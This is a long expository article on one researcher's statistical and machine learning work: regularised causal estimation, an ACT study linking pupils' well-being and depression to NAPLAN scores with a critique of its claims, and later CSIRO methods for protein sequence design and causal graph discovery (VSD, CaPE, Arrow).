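In the example, R = Z − 0.8X, so the relationship becomes Y = 0.2R + 0.66X. R and X are uncorrelated, so shrinking the coefficient on X from 0.66 leaves α at 0.2. If X includes every confounder, R, the remaining variation in the treatment, is as good as random, and Hahn and colleagues compared using it to having a randomised experiment.

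The first stage also has a penalty, so some confounding can remain. If that penalty shrinks 0.8 to 0.7 and the second-stage penalty halves the coefficient of X, α is about 0.29, which is still too high but much better than 0.4.

In one of Hahn and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 people and a true effect of 0.1, naive regularisation overestimated the effect by 0.048 on average, and its intervals contained the true value only 35% of the time. Their method, a Bayesian relative of the two-stage ridge, had a bias of 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Ordinary least squares did just as well, because the sample was large and there were only 51 potential confounders.

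Steinberg and Lattimore warned that machine learning can fail in subtle ways that an inexperienced analyst may miss. They wrote that classical regression is still the right choice in many settings, and that they typically used both methods at Gradient Institute.

### Well-being and NAPLAN results

The main application was a project with the Education Directorate of the Australian Capital Territory, the small territory around Canberra. According to Gradient Institute's *Using causal machine learning to better understand the factors behind school student outcomes*, the Directorate wanted to improve pupils' learning and well-being, and had built an unusually full dataset with psychologists at the Australian National University. The institute used this data to estimate how staff and school leadership affect well-being and test results, and how well-being affects test results.

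The last of these questions led to a journal article, *Youth well-being predicts later academic success* (Cárdenas, Lattimore and colleagues, 2022). Two ANU psychologists, Diana Cárdenas and Katherine Reynolds, worked on it with Lattimore and Steinberg. The pupils were from the ACT, according to the Canberra Times' *ANU study finds link to poor NAPLAN results*.

About 3,400 pupils at 19 high schools filled in a survey in September of grade 8, between 2016 and 2018. It asked about anxiety, depression and positive feelings, which the researchers combined into a well-being index. The outcome was each pupil's score 7–8 months later in the grade 9 NAPLAN, Australia's national literacy and numeracy tests.

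The researchers controlled for 40 variables, including parents' education and occupation, the school's socio-economic status, staff's views of the school and, most importantly, the pupil's grade 7 NAPLAN score. These became 141 columns of data because the researchers gave each category of a variable such as country of birth its own column and added others to mark missing answers.

They fitted five models. Bayesian ridge regression treats every relationship as linear. Two-stage ridge regression and double machine learning keep the effect of the treatment (well-being or depression) linear, but allow the controls to have curved relationships with the treatment and the test score. Both use the part of the treatment that the controls don't explain, which double machine learning finds with decision trees. The other two models, a kernel regression and a set of boosted trees, allow every relationship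 to curve. The table gives the effects from the first three models, in standard deviations of the test score for each standard deviation of the treatment.

| Model | Well-being on numeracy | Well-being on reading | Depression on numeracy | Depression on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ridge | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.044 | −0.039 |
| Two-stage ridge | 0.033 | 0.020 | −0.045 | −0.033 |
| Double machine learning | 0.027 | 0.019 | −0.048 | −0.043 |

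The effects of well-being on reading are not statistically significant, while all the others are. In the two-stage model, a one standard deviation increase in well-being is associated with about 2.2 more points in numeracy (p = .020). A one standard deviation decrease in depression is associated with about 3 more points in numeracy and 2.5 in reading. Anxiety and positive feelings have no significant effect on their own.

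Cárdenas and colleagues also gave these effects as improvements of about 5% for well-being and 7% for depression. The percentages are shares of the average gain in NAPLAN scores between grades 7 and 9, which was 42.52 points in numeracy and 34.80 in reading on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Students make that gain over two years, so 5% of it is a little over a month's progress.

For the two fully curved models, no single coefficient describes the effect. The researchers instead set every pupil's well-being to the same level t in the fitted model, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for other levels:

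average outcome at t ≈ (1/N) × sum of f(xᵢ, t),

where f is the fitted model and xᵢ holds pupil i's controls. The resulting curves, known as partial dependence plots, were mostly straight. Cárdenas and colleagues inferred that there is no critical level of depression at which results begin to suffer. They did not calculate confidence intervals for the curves, so the evidence is thin for the most depressed pupils, the group in which a threshold would matter most.

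Gradient Institute released *Causal Inspection*, software for this kind of plot. It extends scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and refits a model on resampled data to show how uncertain the model's curve is. Steinberg wrote in *Causal Inference* that reporting curved effects requires a new methodology, but according to the software's documentation, the methods come from earlier papers by other researchers. The software's main contribution was to make those methods easier to use.

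### Is well-being the cause?

The grade 7 score is the study's best protection against confounding, since it accounts for much of a pupil's ability and earlier schooling. But the survey took place 16 months after that test. A pupil whose parents separated during those months might become unhappy and also fall behind. Another might become depressed because they started to struggle with mathematics in grade 8, which would reverse the direction of causation. The study has no grade 8 test score that could rule this out.

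Some problems could make the estimate too low. If a pupil was already depressed in grade 7, controlling for that year's score removes part of the harm that depression did. Careless answers to the survey would also tend to weaken the relationship. On the other hand, the depression questionnaire included the statement "I could not get going", which could describe a lack of motivation as easily as low mood.

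Missing pupils are another concern. Of 7,887 pupils with any NAPLAN score in those years, only half had matching survey answers, and participation in each test was just over 80%, compared with about 90% nationally. Unhappy pupils who were doing badly may have been especially likely to miss the survey or a test. All the pupils came from one small territory, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

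The result for depression and numeracy has the strongest statistical support. The abstract gives its p-value as .013, but the results table gives .0012, which is what the reported standard error implies. At .0012, the result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four measures of well-being against two outcomes, unlike the two-stage model's results for overall well-being and numeracy (.020) and for depression and reading (.028). The standard errors treat pupils as independent, although many shared a school. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly studied how these methods behave when some controls describe pupils and others describe schools.

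Even if the effects are causal, they are small. The two-stage model's predictions of numeracy scores were typically off by about 39 points, so knowing a pupil's well-being helps very little in predicting that pupil's score. A small average effect could still matter across a whole school system, but these effects are for a change of a full standard deviation in well-being, which is large. A programme that reduced depression by a fifth of a standard deviation would add about 0.6 of a point in numeracy.

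Machine learning was also less essential than the researchers suggested. They wrote that standard regression could not produce estimates with so many correlated controls, and Steinberg said in ANU Reporter's *Happier kids get better test results* that the amount and complexity of the data required a new approach. But the study had about 24 pupils for each of its 141 controls, enough that including all the controls in a least-squares regression would raise the standard error by only about 2%. Even the easiest case in Steinberg and Lattimore's simulation had only 10 people per confounder. The flexible models were a useful check that the result did not depend on assuming linear relationships, but they changed little. The two-stage model's prediction error for numeracy was only 0.5% lower than the linear model's.

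The publicity made stronger claims than the article. Gradient Institute's *Machine learning helps find links between youth well-being and academic success* announced "clear evidence supporting a causal relationship", established for the first time, and named depression as the primary driver. Cárdenas and colleagues had asked readers to view the results in light of their causal assumptions, and had written that they would need a larger sample to call depression the primary driver with confidence. The institute's "140 background factors" are columns of data derived from 40 variables. ANU Reporter called the effect of depression "large", which is hard to reconcile with 3 points on a scale of 1,000. The article was not always cautious either, and called its own evidence "clear and compelling". But it listed limitations that the announcements left out, including the short follow-up and the use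 of test scores, which are a narrow measure of what pupils learn.

By April 2026, other publications had cited Cárdenas and colleagues 56 times, but there seems to have been no direct replication. Outsiders cannot easily rerun the analysis, because the data belong to the education authority and are not public. In the most comparable later study, *The Relationship between Well-being and Academic Achievement*, Marrone, Lam and colleagues (2024) used NAPLAN scores from about 90,000 pupils in South Australia. After adjusting for social background, they found an effect of emotional well-being of 0.042 on numeracy and 0.010 on reading. These are close to the ACT figures of 0.033 and 0.020, and the effect is again larger for numeracy. Marrone and colleagues did not control for earlier scores and warned against drawing causal conclusions, so the agreement is better evidence for the size of the association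 than for a causal effect. They called the effect of emotional well-being "negligible". Their measure of learning readiness, which covers perseverance, absorption in schoolwork and confidence in one's own ability, had an effect on numeracy nearly three times as large.

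## Work at CSIRO since 2023: generative design and causal discovery

Steinberg left Gradient Institute in 2023. By 2024 he was leading CSIRO's Decisions and Statistical Learning team, according to the slides for *Beyond Predictions* (2024), a talk by his colleague He Zhao. The slides also list Edwin Bonilla, Steinberg's co-author on the 2014 paper about Gaussian processes, as science leader for foundational machine learning.

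Bonilla co-authored all five papers discussed below. Rafael Oliveira and Cheng Soon Ong worked with Steinberg and Bonilla on designing proteins and other sequences, and Zhao worked with them on causality. According to *Select Publications*, Steinberg and Bonilla also contributed to a 2023 workshop paper, led by Tom Blau, on planning a series of experiments. Much of the later work is similarly about deciding what to test or ask next when each answer is expensive.

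### Searching for rare designs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A chain of 237, the longest in Steinberg's experiments, has 20^237 possible versions, hardly any of them useful. A laboratory can test perhaps a thousand at a time. Steinberg, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) set out to train a generative model that proposes only designs likely to score above a chosen threshold, a task they call "active generation". They describe their method, VSD, in *Variational Search Distributions*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2025.

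If x is a design, y its measured score and τ the threshold, Bayes' rule gives the distribution they want:

p(x | y > τ) ∝ p(y > τ | x) × p(x).

The prior, p(x), describes which designs are plausible before any further testing, and can come from a model trained on known sequences. Suppose there are only three designs, with prior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their chances of beating the threshold are 1%, 10% and 90%. Multiplying each design's prior probability by its chance of beating the threshold gives 0.009 in all three cases, so the ideal model would propose each design a third of the time.

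Nobody can list every protein, so VSD uses variational inference. It adjusts a generative model q to maximise

E[log p(y > τ | x)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where the average is over designs that q generates. This has the same form as the objective in the 2014 paper, with the chance of beating the threshold in place of the fit to the measurements. Without the penalty for moving away from the prior, q would propose only the third design in the example, which is a poor way to fill a batch of a thousand tests.

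Each round has four steps:

1. Label every design tested so far 1 if it scored above τ and 0 if it did not.
2. Train a classifier on these labels to estimate p(y > τ | x) for untested designs.
3. Adjust q to maximise the objective, using the classifier's estimates.
4. Generate a batch of designs from q, test them and add the results to the data.

In step 3, the computer generates around a thousand designs from q, gives each the weight log p(y > τ | x) + log p(x) − log q(x), and makes the designs with above-average weights more probable. It repeats this many times without laboratory tests. This method is needed because a sequence of letters has no in-between values, so the computer cannot nudge a protein slightly in a better direction. To look for the single best design, the user raises τ from round to round.

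A trained classifier can therefore provide the probability the method needs, much as one did in Steinberg's fairness measures. A Gaussian process can also provide it, but becomes slow with many thousands of results. The classifier's labels discard information, however, because a design that just missed the threshold and one that failed completely are both labelled 0.

Steinberg and colleagues proved that, with a Gaussian process and under certain assumptions, the divergence between the estimated and true target distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tests. They also compared the method with a hypothetical searcher who knows every design's true score. The expected gap in successes between the two grows no faster than √t, so the gap per test tends to zero.

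The guarantee for classifiers is much weaker. For an infinitely wide neural network and sequences of M letters, the bound shrinks roughly as t^(−1/(2(M+1))). Halving the bound takes 4^(M+1) times as many tests, or about a thousand times as many for four letters and about 10^143 times as many for 237. The method may do far better in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does.

The most convincing experiments used three collections of DNA and protein sequences in which biologists had measured almost every possible sequence, so the computer could look up real results. With 10 rounds of 128 designs, VSD did best on most measures of how many different successful designs each method found. Two evolutionary methods, which mutate good sequences at random, worked well on the smallest problem but fell behind on the larger ones. A version of the objective without the penalty did badly on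 all three because its generative model collapsed onto a single design.

VSD was also among the leading methods at finding the best version of two longer proteins. This is weaker evidence, because the results came from neural networks trained on laboratory data rather than from new laboratory tests. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledged that some of these networks predict poorly for unfamiliar sequences. On artificial functions that imitate the difficulty of protein design, VSD beat an older generative method called CbAS and was about as good as LaMBO-2, which uses a diffusion model.

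### Several objectives, and no classifier

A protein engineer may want a protein that is both stable and active, but improving one property can harm the other. Steinberg, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets*, adapted VSD to this problem. Their classifier predicts whether a design belongs to the Pareto set, which contains every design for which no other design is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The generative model takes the user's preferred trade-off as an input, so a user who later decides that stability matters more can generate different designs without retraining the model.

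The new method had mixed results. Established methods did better on two standard test problems with two objectives each, but they could not handle a problem with six objectives, where the new method beat the one remaining competitor. On artificial protein-like sequences, it performed about as well as VSD. In a simulation of red fluorescent proteins, with stability and exposed surface area as the objectives, LaMBO-2 led at first but the new method overtook it. The ability to change the trade-off between objectives afterwards seems a clearer advantage than any gain in search performance.

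In VSD, any error in the classifier carries over into the generative model. Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025) removed the classifier, or "reward model", in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*. One version of their method borrows from direct preference optimisation, a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers. It makes the better of two tested designs more probable relative to the worse one. This ignores how much better that design was, so other versions weight each design by its score.

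On a small word puzzle, the new method ran three times as fast as VSD on average. On a simulated fluorescent protein, VSD was better at increasing stability, while most versions of the new method were far better at increasing surface area. Oliveira and colleagues found that staying close to the starting proteins worked best for stability, while exploring more widely worked best for surface area. An engineer may not know in advance which kind of problem they have.

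All these tests used simulations or existing measurements. Steinberg says the researchers have also applied the methods to actual protein engineering, in a 2025 preprint.

### Why data leave several causal graphs possible

In the school studies at Gradient Institute, the researchers had to supply the causal graph themselves. Causal discovery means learning the graph from data. Take three facts about pupils: how well they sleep, their mood and their marks. Suppose that sleep and marks correlate across all pupils, but not among pupils in the same mood. Three graphs explain this equally well:

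- sleep → mood → marks
- marks → mood → sleep
- sleep ← mood → marks

A programme to improve sleep would raise marks only if the first graph is right. Data from more pupils would not show which graph is right, because all three imply the same pattern of correlations. The data do rule out sleep → mood ← marks, under which sleep and marks would not correlate overall. Sometimes the shape of the data reveals the direction of an effect, for instance when effects are curved, but this requires further assumptions. The number of possible graphs also grows extremely fast with the number of variables, and 11 variables allow about 3 × 10^22 graphs without loops.

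### Asking an expert

A teacher might know which way some of the arrows point. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026), accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, proposed a way to choose which questions to ask such an expert. The method, CaPE, starts with several hundred or more candidate graphs that another method has generated from the data. It then presents the expert with one pair of variables at a time. The expert can answer that A directly affects B, that B directly affects A, or that neither directly affects the other.

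CaPE chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(average of the graphs' predictions) − average of H(each graph's prediction).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and each prediction gives the probabilities of the expert's three possible answers. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. If half the graphs have A → B and half have B → A, the average prediction is 47.5%, 47.5% and 5%, with an entropy of 0.86. Each graph's own prediction has an entropy of 0.39, so the expected gain is 0.46. The gain is zero if all the graphs agree about a pair or if the expert would only be guessing.

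After each answer, CaPE multiplies every graph's weight by the probability that the expert would give that answer if the graph were true. In the example, the answer "A affects B" raises the combined weight of the graphs with A → B from 50% to about 95%. The other graphs keep the remaining 5%, so later answers can raise their weight again if the expert was wrong. When a few graphs hold most of the weight, CaPE copies them and tries small random changes, such as reversing an arrow, to keep some variety.

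Bonilla and colleagues tested CaPE on measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells, a common benchmark named after its first author, Karen Sachs. A program, rather than a human expert, answered the questions using the published reference graph, with occasional errors. The table shows the average number of differences from the reference graph, which started at about 28.8.

| Questions asked | CaPE | Most uncertain pair | Random pair |
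|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

Choosing questions carefully made almost no difference at first and helped most at around 20 questions. By 40, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between runs. Eleven variables make only 55 pairs, so 40 questions could cover most of them. The reference graph has 17 arrows, so a blank graph would have scored 17. On a score that rewards correct arrows (0 for a blank graph, 1 for a perfect one), CaPE rose from 0.22 to 0.60.

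A test on 50 genes in leukaemia cells is stronger evidence for the method, because it used only 200 questions for 1,225 pairs of genes. All the methods got slightly worse at first. From about 100 questions on, CaPE clearly outperformed the others, including one that fixed its list of questions at the start and soon stopped improving.

Real experts will not make errors in exactly the way CaPE assumes. In simulations, Bonilla and colleagues reversed 15% of the expert's arrows, or changed 20% of them to "neither", and CaPE still did as well as the alternatives or better. They also proved that CaPE eventually settles on the true graph, or one equivalent to it, if it queries the expert repeatedly about every doubtful pair and the right answer is always the most likely. But a teacher who wrongly believes that low marks cause low mood will probably say so every time. CaPE treats each repetition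 as new evidence, so it would give the mistaken belief a higher and higher probability.

### Arrow

Most methods of causal discovery start from scratch on each dataset, which can take a long time. In *Arrow*, Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead trained one neural network on more than 100 million synthetic datasets whose true graphs they knew. Given a new dataset, the network predicts a graph in a fraction of a second, without retraining. Ryan Thompson, of the University of Technology Sydney, and Zhao contributed equally to the paper, and Steinberg and Bonilla were co-authors.

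Arrow splits the problem in two. For each pair of variables j and k, it estimates the probability ν that an arrow connects them. It also gives each variable a score s, and variables with higher scores come earlier in the causal order. The probability of an arrow from j to k is then

ν × σ(s_j − s_k),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ν is 0.8 and j scores one point higher than k, the probability is 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58 for j → k and 0.22 for k → j. To draw the graph, Arrow keeps the pairs with ν above 0.5 and points each arrow from the higher score to the lower. Every arrow follows the same order, so the graph can't contain a loop.

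The table compares Arrow with DAGMA, which starts from scratch each time and was the closest competitor, or joint closest, on these five datasets. The figures are errors, scaled so that a graph with no arrows scores 1. The first four rows use data simulated from graphs from real applications. The last row uses the real Sachs measurements, with a 20-arrow version of the reference graph.

| Dataset | Variables | Arrow | DAGMA |
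|---|---|---|---|
| ECOLI70 | 46 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| MAGIC-NIAB | 44 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MAGIC-IRRI | 64 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| ARTH150 | 107 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Sachs | 11 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

Arrow took about 0.01 seconds on each, and DAGMA took between 0.9 and 18 seconds. In the last row, Arrow had the lowest error of the six methods Thompson and colleagues tried, and they concluded from this that it "transfers to this real biological setting". By this measure, though, all six methods did worse than a blank graph. On another set of synthetic benchmarks, Arrow had the lowest average error in two cases out of six. SEA, which took about 200 times as long, had the lowest in three.

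The synthetic training limits what Arrow can do. When Thompson and colleagues changed one feature of the test data at a time, Arrow performed well on new kinds of graph and noise, but its accuracy fell noticeably when the relationships between variables had shapes not seen in training. They warn that it may also do worse on data with hidden confounders, feedback loops or a mixture of numbers and categories, all of which are common in practice. Users cannot easily tell when Arrow has done badly, because it returns a complete graph either way.

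Arrow also reports only one graph when several fit the data, as the survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Its internal probabilities only partly solve this problem. If the three graphs of sleep, mood and marks are equally likely, Arrow can give each individual arrow the right probability. But because it treats links and order as independent, it must then give a probability of one in six to sleep → mood ← marks, which the data rule out. It would report sleep ← mood → marks, with no sign that the other two graphs fit equally well.

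Other researchers are already working on these gaps. The survey describes TabPFN-CFM, a 2026 model that approximates the posterior over graphs. *FoundCause* (2026), which cites Arrow, presents a model for data with hidden confounders.

### Back to pupils' well-being

Two grants fund causal discovery and related work on schools. CSIRO lists one from the ACT Government for 2025–2026, "Causal discovery on linked datasets for improving wellbeing". The other, for 2026–2029, is an Australian Research Council Linkage grant to identify "key supports and high-impact school practices" for student well-being. Zhao outlined the plan in 2024, which was to combine surveys, school records and test results, learn a causal graph from them, estimate the effects and then advise on policy.

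Arrow in its present form does not suit such data well. Its training covered at most 2,000 rows and 100 variables, but the data for the 2022 study of well-being and test results had more rows and columns, and many of the columns were categorical. CaPE looks more promising because an education department can find teachers and psychologists to question. However, the 40 variables behind those columns make 780 pairs, and CaPE, like Arrow, assumes that the data include every confounder.
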